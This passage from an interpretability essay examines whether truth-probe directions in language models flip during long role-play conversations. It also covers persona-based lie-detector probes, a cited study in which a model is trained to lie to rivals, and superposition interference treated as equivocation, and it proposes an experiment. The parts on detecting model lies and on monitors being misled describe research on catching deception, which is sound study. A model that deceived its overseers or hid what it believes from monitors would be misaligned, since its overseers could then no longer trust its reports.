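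Stories had far less effect than the conversations did. The scores hardly moved after a story the user had requested about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. Reading about an idea therefore isn't enough to produce the full reversal, and it seems to matter that the model appears as the speaker who holds the idea.

The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and barely present in the 4-billion-parameter one. Size itself could explain this, or the smallest model may just be worse at using context. Either way, using a larger model does not obviously prevent the reversals.

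Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few conversations and concepts, and that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. They also recorded the activations after the answer appeared, so they can't say whether the direction helped produce it. They did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

### Three explanations of the reversal

A score along a direction can change during a conversation without the direction changing its meaning, just as a thermometer that reads 10 in the morning and 20 at noon still measures temperature. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes a case of this kind, in which the activations of Llama 3.1 8B move between regions for different emotions as a story turns from happy to sad. The emotion each region represents can stay the same throughout.

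By analogy, the factuality direction might still mean "true", and Gemma might have come to represent the claims about chakras as true. Lampinen and colleagues think role-play fits their results better than a change of belief does. Their best evidence is the argument between two copies of the model, where its beliefs would have to reverse every time the speaker changed.

Alternatively, the direction's content may have changed, so that a high score meant "true" at the start of the conversation and something else at the end. Or its content may have stayed the same, something like "what fits the role being played", and only the researchers' label was wrong. At the start the role is a truthful assistant, so whatever fits the role is also true.

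It helps to be more specific about the role, because a speaker's beliefs and words can differ. Someone playing opposite day says false things while knowing what is true, whereas the speaker in the chakra conversation appears to believe what he says. The table shows which answer should score higher on three hypotheses about what a direction tracks, and which answer did score higher:

| | General question, no conversation | General question, opposite day | Chakra question after that conversation |
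|---|---|---|---|
| If it tracks truth | true | true | true |
| If it tracks the expected answer | true | false | false |
| If it tracks what the role believes | true | true | false |
| First direction | true | false | false |
| Direction trained on opposite day | true | true | false |

In every column, the first direction matches "the expected answer" and the second, more demanding one matches "what the role believes". Both labels fit better than "factuality". But the researchers trained the second direction to give the result in the middle column, so only the last column tests its label, and the direction could equally be a mixture of truth and something else.

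A steering experiment gives some support to the idea that content really changed. The researchers fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer and added it to the activations. This made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" with no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. The reversal suggests that the direction's function for later layers changed, which is hard to explain as a labelling mistake. However, the effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation, and the other experiments used a different direction.

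### Separating truth from what usually goes with it

Choosing between the hypotheses requires cases where their predictions differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead without such cases. In the paper's game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its prompt and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. When the model talks to allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either.

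He measured the probes by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a true bit of 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen case with a true bit of 0. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0. In a version of Gemma 2 trained until it lied to rivals every time, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

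The two candidate labels are exact opposites for rivals, so the probe that scored 0.006 as a detector of truth scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. It had been an excellent probe with the wrong name. (The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may only have found a copy of the input. Neither point rescues the conclusion that the truth was gone.)

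Lampinen and colleagues' first direction has the same ambiguity, and adding opposite-day questions removes it. But those questions can't separate truth from the role's beliefs, because the speaker on opposite day has true beliefs. Separating them requires a role with false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used 15 personas for this, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes by placing both the true and the false answer to each question under the same persona prompt.

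Several probes that had seemed reliable failed a later test. One probe's score fell to 0.328 from 0.901 in the earlier test, where each answer kept the prompt that had produced it. The earlier test had paired every false answer with a persona prompt and every true answer with the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. Further tests suggested that many of the probes tracked how likely an answer was or whether it complied with instructions.

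Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and on questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 under the personas in Llama 3.3 70B. It also scored perfectly in a test where a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not instructed to say it. Across three models, including Gemma 3 27B, it scored at least 0.900 in the persona tests. A model can therefore play a character who rejects a fact while its activations still distinguish that fact from the falsehood.

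The probe was trained similarly to Lampinen and colleagues' second direction, and both teams used Gemma 3 27B, yet only one of the two directions followed the facts. The persona tests used a one-line prompt followed by a single question, so the length of the conversation may explain the difference. The teams also used different training questions and recorded activations at different tokens.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also found that role-play by itself need not move a truth direction very far. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Fine-tuning the model to play the figure raised these scores by only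 0.05. When someone challenged the false claims, the model defended them 14% of the time.

More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended such claims 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, was for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's message, not in the model's own answer, but they report that scoring statements in the assistant's message made little difference, so placement probably does not explain the contrast with Gemma.

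Researchers could next run von Klinski and colleagues' probe through the chakra conversation. If the probe keeps tracking the facts while Lampinen and colleagues' direction flips, "factuality" was too strong a label for that direction from the start. If the probe flips too, researchers could train a new one on the late turns. If the new probe finds the facts along a different direction, that would suggest that the model had reorganised its representations and that what the old direction represented had changed.

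Retraining a probe can also give misleading results. Jayabahu compared a probe retrained for a new prompt with one carried over from an earlier prompt. Both were perfect on allies, but on the same rival cases the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the older one 0.986. The model and its activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes. Interchange interventions would therefore be a useful complement. One could copy the component along a direction from a late turn into an early one and test whether it affects later layers in the same way as a high score formed early on.

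### An equivocation in the interpreter's argument

Suppose a company uses the factuality direction to monitor a chatbot. After a long conversation, an engineer reasons as follows:

- Answers with a high score are ones the model represents as factual.
- The answers in favour of chakras now have a high score.
- So the model represents those answers as factual.

If the direction tracks what fits the role, the engineer's argument faces the repair dilemma again, because the meaning of his label "factual" shifts. If "factual" means "fitting for the role", the data support the first line, but the conclusion is only that praise of chakras suits a character who praises chakras. To conclude that the model has changed its view of the world, the engineer needs "factual" to mean "true" throughout, and then the first line is false in long conversations.

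By the working test, the model has not equivocated, because the vector means "fits the role" both when one layer writes it and when another uses it to choose an answer. An engineer who blamed the model would be attributing his own ambiguity to it. Asking for his reasons, as Stoneham recommends, would quickly show that the ambiguity is his, because all his evidence for the label comes from short prompts in which being true and fitting the role coincide.

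If the direction's content did change, later layers may change along with it, so that every step within a given turn uses the new content correctly. The risk is greater between turns, because transformers that process text from left to right don't revise the vectors of earlier tokens, and attention heads at a late turn can still read them. If a high score meant "true" at the start and now means "what this character believes", a head that reads the old vector by the new convention would misread it, much as the housemate misread Monday's note on Tuesday. This would be equivocation by the model itself. None of these experiments tests for it, because they all score new questions and answers added at the end of the prompt.

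### A neuron with three labels

A label that fits one body of text can also fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early example from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. To find out what a neuron responds to, they looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each source. In text from the question site Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, as in accounts of the Battle of Britain. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A researcher who had used only one of these sources would have had a convincing label but no evidence of the other two patterns. Across four datasets,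 the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

The neuron makes the same calculation for every sentence, even though it seems to mean three things. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that sentences from different sources occupy different regions of the activation space, and that neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things. So the sentences furthest along any direction will often share a topic, which will depend on the source. Similarly, someone who learned the word "tall" from the tallest individual in each place might decide that it means "teacher" at a primary school and "giraffe" at a zoo.

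Directions chosen at random produced the illusion just as often. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% for sets of ten sentences drawn at random. Annotators also differed in how easily they saw patterns, which the researchers list as another cause.

Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of the word-neuron pairs tested. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is far more than chance would produce. So some directions do have stable associations, but a list of top examples from one dataset can't show which ones.

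### Sparse autoencoders and features over time

Researchers now rely less on single neurons and more on the features of sparse autoencoders. If x is the activation vector, D the learned dictionary of feature directions and z the list of feature strengths, training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a penalty R(z), weighted by λ, that grows as more features become active. Researchers normally label a feature once and use that label wherever the feature occurs.

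Lampinen and colleagues point out that this practice assumes a feature means the same thing throughout a text. They did not test any sparse autoencoders, but *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related assumption. The formula treats every token separately, which amounts to assuming that a token's features are statistically independent of those of earlier tokens, and that about the same number of features is enough at every point in a text.

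Neither assumption fits the activations Lubana and colleagues measured. The number of dimensions needed to describe a token's vector grew steadily with the token's position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in a vector. When the permitted number of features can't express everything in a vector, the autoencoder has to divide up what it describes. The researchers prove that two nearly identical vectors can then receive different sets of features.

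They connect this with feature splitting, in which several features each represent part of what a researcher would regard as one concept. References to Monday, for example, might activate one feature early in a plan for the week and another near its end. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for "words beginning with S" might stay inactive on "snake" because the feature for "snake" already represents the word's first letter.

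Both faults can lead an interpreter to mistake an inactive feature for an absent concept. With splitting, she may conclude that the model has stopped representing Monday when a different feature has taken over. With absorption, a label that fits many examples can be wrong for others. Neither fault shows that the model has confused two concepts, since the distinction may be missing only from the interpreter's set of features.

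Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis as an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders. It divides each activation vector into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a new part, and only the new part has to be sparse. It reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders did. The predictable part followed the events of a story, while the features of ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by the word itself, so that one "and" resembled another wherever it occurred. Ait Hou and Hwa similarly found features that responded to both senses of an ambiguous word. These comparisons concern whole sets of features, so they don't establish whether any particular feature keeps its meaning.

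The researchers also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. The features of ordinary autoencoders grouped the words as if "the old man" were a phrase, while the predictable part grouped them according to the correct reading. Someone relying on the ordinary features might therefore conclude that the model had misunderstood the sentence.

But the correct grouping can't show that the vector for "man" already represents a verb, because Gemma computes that vector before it processes "the boat". If the model interprets "man" as a verb, it must do so at those later words, so a researcher would have to examine their vectors.

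## Is superposition interference a form of equivocation?

A researcher who mislabels a feature may equivocate when describing a model, even if the model makes no mistake. Superposition gives reason to suspect that the model equivocates too, because if two features' directions overlap, a later step can respond to one feature as if it were the other.

Suppose that a language model's direction for "venomous" overlaps with its directions for "striped" and "tropical". The model reads a passage about a clownfish, which is striped, tropical and harmless. The two active features produce a false reading along "venomous", and a later step warns the user not to touch the fish. The case for calling this equivocation has four premises:

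1. Networks draw inferences through intermediate representations, which one step writes and later steps reuse.
2. In superposition, one vehicle serves several contents.
3. A later step can't always tell which content an earlier step wrote.
4. So some of the network's conclusions depend on a shift of content.

Premises 1 to 3 show at most that such shifts are possible. To meet the working test, a shift must also go uncorrected and affect the conclusion. There are objections to each premise and to calling the result a fallacy.

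### Do networks draw inferences?

Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, defends the Taking Condition, under which a person infers q from p only if she takes p to support q and concludes q for that reason. He imagines a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and then always thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the man hasn't inferred it, because he doesn't take his own fun as evidence of suffering. Requiring instead that the first thought actually support the second wouldn't work, because people can also infer conclusions that their premises don't support.

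If this is right, premise 1 is false. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian explicitly excludes machines from inference. He argues that we hold people responsible for how well they reason, but if a machine goes wrong, we hold at most its designers, builders or users responsible. He does allow that content-dependent transitions may be a good account of what people are tempted to call inference in machines.

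The Taking Condition is controversial even for people. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a less demanding account based on what they call bare inferential transitions. Such a transition has three requirements:

- Both mental states have parts, as sentences do.
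- The mind's architecture includes a rule that leads from the first state to the second because of how those parts are arranged.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the transition.

For example, someone who thinks "Bertha is a brown cow" will normally go on to "Bertha is a cow" without having to think about the rule or approve of it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and others as evidence that people infer unconsciously. People saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made them quicker to process q. Flashing q did not make them quicker to process p, as it should have if p and q were merely associated.

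It isn't clear that networks meet even this standard. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require the rule to be logical, meaning that it applies whatever the subject matter. On their account, a system with a built-in routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule but doesn't infer. A model's step from Texas to Austin looks like that routine. It would be an inference only if the model also represented "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a premise, and that fact may exist only in the weights. The attention heads that complete syllogisms about A, B and C are better candidates for inference, since the letters have no subject matter. But Fodor and McLaughlin disagreed with Smolensky about whether a network's activations have parts in the required sense.

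The best reply is that premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs. Boghossian distinguishes an inference, which is a movement of thought, from an argument, which is a set of propositions. The fallacy of four terms is a fault in arguments. If a network's intermediate states have contents, we can write down the argument its steps correspond to and count the terms. The program that classified pasta as a utensil did not take its premises to support its conclusion, but the argument it followed is still equivocal.

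Premise 1 can therefore be just that later steps depend on the contents of earlier ones. Mere association could satisfy this premise, so the conclusion is weaker. The argument would show that networks produce equivocal arguments, but not that they reason badly, or even that they reason. This weaker conclusion seems acceptable. Millière (2026) traces disputes about the abilities of language models to much older disagreements about language and cognition, and a claim about wrong answers shouldn't depend on resolving those.

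### Is the neuron the wrong unit?

Premise 2 is clearly true if the vehicle is a single neuron. But later steps usually depend on weighted sums of many neurons, and the other neurons usually resolve the ambiguity of any one. An objector can therefore say that the real vehicle is the direction, and that each feature has its own direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines superposition in terms of directions for a similar reason, since neurons can be polysemantic even when no directions overlap.

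This objection exposes a flaw in how people might first put the argument for machine equivocation. The argument itself equivocates if "vehicle" means a neuron in premise 2 and a whole vector in premise 3.

We can repair it by noticing that a later step receives a vector, not a direction, and computes a reading from that vector, such as a dot product. When directions overlap, different features can produce the same reading, and sometimes even the same vector. In the scheme that stores red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another, all three colours at equal strength add up to the zero vector, which also represents no colour. A network that stored coloured light this way would represent white and black identically, so no later computation could distinguish them.

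However, such collisions must be rare, because by the survey's definition features are in superposition only if a single decoder recovers each of them closely on average. For example, if two features are stored in one dimension at +1 and −1, and each is independently present on 5% of inputs, they cancel out on only one input in 400. A ReLU decoder recovers about 95% of the variation in each feature, whereas the best linear decoder recovers only 50%. So whether a later step can distinguish the two features depends partly on what that step computes. A researcher who used a linear probe in this case might wrongly conclude that the network had lost the distinction.

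Premise 2 is therefore true of readings and, on unusual inputs, of whole vectors. But it would be misleading to call a typical vector in superposition ambiguous.

### Does training teach later steps to adjust?

Training penalises wrong predictions, so it should favour later steps that adjust for interference. If training always produced such steps, premise 3 would be false. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for signs of this adjustment in six language models (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026). They rotated an activation vector from an early layer slightly towards a chosen direction and measured how much the activations near the end of the network changed.

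Small turns had almost no effect. The researchers then found how far they had to turn the vector before the effect passed a threshold, first towards single features such as wealth or gender and then towards mixtures of two. Interference usually consists of small contributions from many features, so a network that corrects for it should tolerate mixtures better than single features. They fitted the results with the equation

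(x/a)^p + (y/b)^p = 1

where x and y are the amounts of the two features at the threshold, and a and b are the amounts needed when each occurs alone. If p is 2, the network treats a mixture no differently from a single feature. A higher p means that it tolerates more of the mixture.

In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", compared with 2.03 to 2.05 for the control directions. In the other five models, p was also above 2 for directions built from contrasting prompts.

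The difference is consistent but small. If p is 2.42, an even mixture of two equally sensitive features need only be about 6% larger than a single feature to have the same effect. The true p may be higher, since the researchers' directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that the tolerance of small changes might be general robustness unrelated to correcting interference.

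A network doesn't always need to correct overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes constructive interference, in which features that often occur together reinforce each other's readings. Lionfish, for example, are striped, tropical and venomous. A model that had read mostly about lionfish might do better with the overlap than without it. Its warning about the clownfish would then be a bad guess from a usually reliable cue, which needn't involve any change of meaning.

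Premise 3 still holds in a limited form, because training can adjust later steps only to the kinds of context it includes. Error correction can also strengthen a large false reading, as in the example with five features in a plane.

Interference may be most likely to produce plausible mistakes among related concepts. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where a model makes concepts overlap because they are related. For example, the days of the week may share a few dimensions because representing their order requires it. If a step that finds the next day misread Monday as Tuesday, it would answer "Wednesday", the correct output for the wrong day. This error would look much more like equivocation than a random word would.

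### False premise or shift of meaning?

The most serious objection is to premise 4. It says that interference inserts a false premise and leaves the rest of the inference alone. If V stands for whatever the reading along "venomous" means, the network's argument about the clownfish is:

- This fish is V.
- Anything V is dangerous to touch.
- So this fish is dangerous to touch.

If V means "venomous" throughout, the argument is valid but its first premise is false. If V means "striped and tropical" throughout, the first premise is true and the second is false. If V means "striped and tropical" in the first premise and "venomous" in the second, both premises are true and the argument is invalid.

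This is the repair dilemma again, and it can't settle the question because an ordinary false premise produces the same pattern, as Stoneham showed with the bats. He proposed looking at what supports each premise. Here, the passage supports the claim that the fish is striped and tropical, and the model's training supports the rule that venomous things are dangerous. Each premise seems well supported, but under a different meaning, as he expects in an equivocation.

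However, that conclusion assumes that the reading means "striped and tropical" at some point. When steam sets off a fire alarm, the alarm means "fire" throughout, not "steam" and then "fire", and it is wrong. If it meant whatever sets it off, it would mean "fire or steam" and could never give a false alarm. Similarly, if no part of the network ever uses the reading along "venomous" as a sign of stripes and warm water, the reading probably means only "venomous" and is false.

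Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of mistakes supports this verdict. They regard a misinference as a performance error, caused either by another system interrupting the reasoning or by something at a lower level, such as the state of the neurons. The overlap between two directions is a lower-level cause. On their view, a network could have a good rule about venomous animals and still give a wrong answer when interference disrupts the rule's application.

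The best reply is that some readings may have two regular uses. Suppose one later step uses a reading to predict words about venom, and another uses it to predict words about coral reefs. Each step works well on the inputs training shaped it for. When a passage about a clownfish produces the reading with its reef content, the venom step treats it as a sign of venom. Both contents are real in this case because the network relies on each elsewhere.

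So premise 4 doesn't follow from interference alone. It also needs evidence that the vehicle has a second established content. Most interference readings probably don't have one, because they are sums of small contributions from whichever features happen to be active.

### Must a fallacy look valid?

On a traditional definition, a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but isn't. Presumably nothing seems valid to a layer of a network, so an objector might accept all four premises and still deny that the result is a fallacy.

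An important feature of equivocation is that it resembles good reasoning. One could still call interference equivocation on the grounds that it meets the definition used here, but that would overlook this resemblance, since the definition requires only a shift of content and a conclusion that depends on the content staying the same.

A better reply begins with Boghossian's remark that a wired-in transition can be anything at all, because no thinker has to approve of it. His example is an imaginary creature that goes directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary person couldn't infer the theorem that way, since she wouldn't take the axioms to support it without a proof. Boghossian uses the example to separate wired-in transitions from inferences, but it also suggests what "seems valid" could mean for a machine, namely that the later step does exactly what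 it would correctly do if it had received the other content. Noise can push a network towards any output, while an equivocation leads to one that would have been right in a different case.

People can also reason in ways they reject. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a logician who holds a theory on which modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q", is invalid. Her mind still makes the transition automatically, although she would reject it if asked. They reserve the term "rich inferential transition" for a transition that the person is disposed to endorse with a thought of the form "p, therefore q".

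A language model could write "therefore" between two sentences without using the first to reach the second, even though the word may look like an endorsement of the inference. So an argument that seems valid to a reader is poor evidence of what happened inside the model.

### Five cases

The working test gives different results for the faults that people might call equivocation in a network. "Yes" in the middle columns means the case meets the condition.

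| Case | Reuses a vehicle? | Content differs? | No adjustment? | Conclusion depends on sameness? | Equivocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron | yes | no | no | sometimes | no |
| Interference reading | yes | usually no | sometimes | sometimes | usually no |
| Unresolved word sense | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if it occurs |
| Direction that flips in conversation | possibly | possibly | unknown | unknown | untested |
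| Entity stored separately as subject and object | no | no | no | yes | no |

A polysemantic neuron may represent one thing on one input and another on the next, much as "bat" means different things in a book about caves and a book about baseball. This ambiguity alone is not equivocation. On any one input, later steps normally read the neuron together with others and recover the content that the earlier step wrote.

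An interference reading usually fails the second condition because no earlier step wrote different content along that direction. In that case, the reading is a false alarm, and the step that uses it may be valid. This conclusion changes if the reading has two regular uses.

An unresolved word sense is the clearest candidate for equivocation. In the Georgia example, where a later step treats the country as the American state, all four conditions hold if nothing else in the activations corrects the mistake. This conclusion is conditional because contextual embeddings usually separate the senses of a word. And if the vector had no determinate content, as Camp says of the name "Charley", there would not be two contents to shift between. The Georgia case doesn't require superposition, because it involves a single direction with two contents rather than overlap between different directions.

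The flip that Lampinen and colleagues found would involve equivocation only if the model misread a vector from an early turn while processing a late one. Their experiments didn't test whether this happens.

When a model stores an entity separately as subject and as object, it has two representations with the same content, so it is likely to miss a conclusion, as in Wang and Sun's experiments on the Reversal Curse.

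### Telling equivocation from noise

If networks do equivocate, their mistakes should differ from those that noise causes in at least three ways.

- *The wrong conclusion should fit the other content.* A model that misreads Georgia the country as Georgia the state should answer "Atlanta". Noise should produce a wider range of answers.
- *The mistake should recur.* It should return whenever an earlier step writes the first content in the same kind of context. When the other content is really present, the same later step should give the same answer, this time correctly.
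- *Separating the two directions should remove it.* Noise comes from many features at once, so separating one pair should make little difference.

These predictions can all hold for an error that may be a plain false premise rather than equivocation. Suppose the direction for "venomous" overlaps so strongly with the direction for "striped" that a striped fish regularly produces a false reading of "venomous". The conclusion will fit venomous animals, the mistake will recur, and separating the two directions will remove it.

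We can distinguish equivocation from a false premise by checking each premise separately. In the syllogism about women, each premise is true under the meaning of "man" that it uses. An equivocating network should still treat the vector as Georgia the country when asked where Stalin was born, and treat it as the state only when a later step looks up the capital. A network with a false premise should get the birthplace wrong too.

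*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* grades claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can detect the feature, and the highest is that an account of the feature correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to. A claim that a network equivocates is about how two steps use the same vector, so it belongs near the top of this scale and requires demanding evidence.

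### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal. It uses invented facts, so that the researchers know everything the model has learned.

1. Train a small transformer on facts such as "Ada's home town is Moren" and "Moren's river is the Tull", and on some of the two-step questions that combine them. Use 2,000 towns but only 64 dimensions, so that the towns' directions have to overlap. If the directions were random, about a thousand of the two million pairs of towns would have a cosine above 0.4.
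2. Find the vector that represents each town between the two steps. Choose pairs with a high positive cosine, such as Moren and Kesh, whose river is the Brand. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlap as the kind most likely to produce harmful false activations. For each pair, also choose a comparison town whose direction is perpendicular to Moren's.
3. Test the model on new two-step questions and collect the mistakes. When it gets the river of Ada's home town wrong, count how often it answers "the Brand" and how often it names the comparison town's river.
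4. Take the vector for Ada's home town from each failed run and copy it into a run of the simpler question "Ben's home town is", where Ben comes from somewhere else. If the model answers "Moren", the vector still means Moren to that step. If it answers "Kesh", the first step had already written the wrong town.
5. Remove the overlap from the vector in the failed run and see whether the answer becomes "the Tull". As a control, make a change of the same size in a random direction.
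6. Retrain the model with a penalty on the overlap between Moren and Kesh alone, and repeat the test.

Step 5 needs a little arithmetic. Let m and k be the directions of Moren and Kesh, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.4. Replacing m with

(m − 0.4k) / 0.84

reduces the reading along k from 0.4 to 0 and keeps the reading along m at 1. Subtracting 0.4k removes the overlap, and dividing by 0.84 restores the strength of the reading for Moren.

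The results should distinguish three explanations:

| Explanation | Wrong answers | Town named in step 4 | After separating the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | mostly the Brand | Moren | mistakes disappear |
| False premise from one strong overlap | mostly the Brand | Kesh | mistakes disappear |
| Noise from many features | scattered over many rivers | varies | little change |

The experiment also needs cases where the answer is known in advance. The researchers could give two towns the same name, train the model on facts about both, and provide no context that tells them apart. If the tests failed to detect equivocation there, a negative result for Moren and Kesh would mean little. The researchers could also add random vectors to the activations in other runs to see what kinds of mistakes noise causes.

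If the model hardly ever gives Kesh's river for Moren, that would support the view that training teaches later steps to adjust, at least in a small model with tidy facts. A positive result would show that superposition can cause equivocation, but not that it often does so in large models, whose vectors have thousands of dimensions.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, comes close to parts of this proposal. It hypothesizes that if one neuron responds to both "red" and "square", a model may confuse a red circle with a green square. To measure sharing for each pair of features drawn from a set of 16 visual features, it adds up the proportion of each neuron's response that goes to the two features. A neuron that responds only to red adds as much to this score as one that responds equally to red and square, so a high score doesn't show that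 the features share neurons. Even if they did, their directions might still be perpendicular.

Miller and colleagues come closest to the separation test, because they reduced the overlap between features and then swapped one feature for another. They also derived an upper limit on a swap's unwanted effects, which falls as the average squared overlap between features falls. They examined how cleanly a swap worked, but not whether overlap had caused the model's own mistakes. In their arithmetic problems, the answer did not depend on the feature they changed. They ran further swaps with locations and animals, and using locations in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" would make the answer depend on the changed feature.
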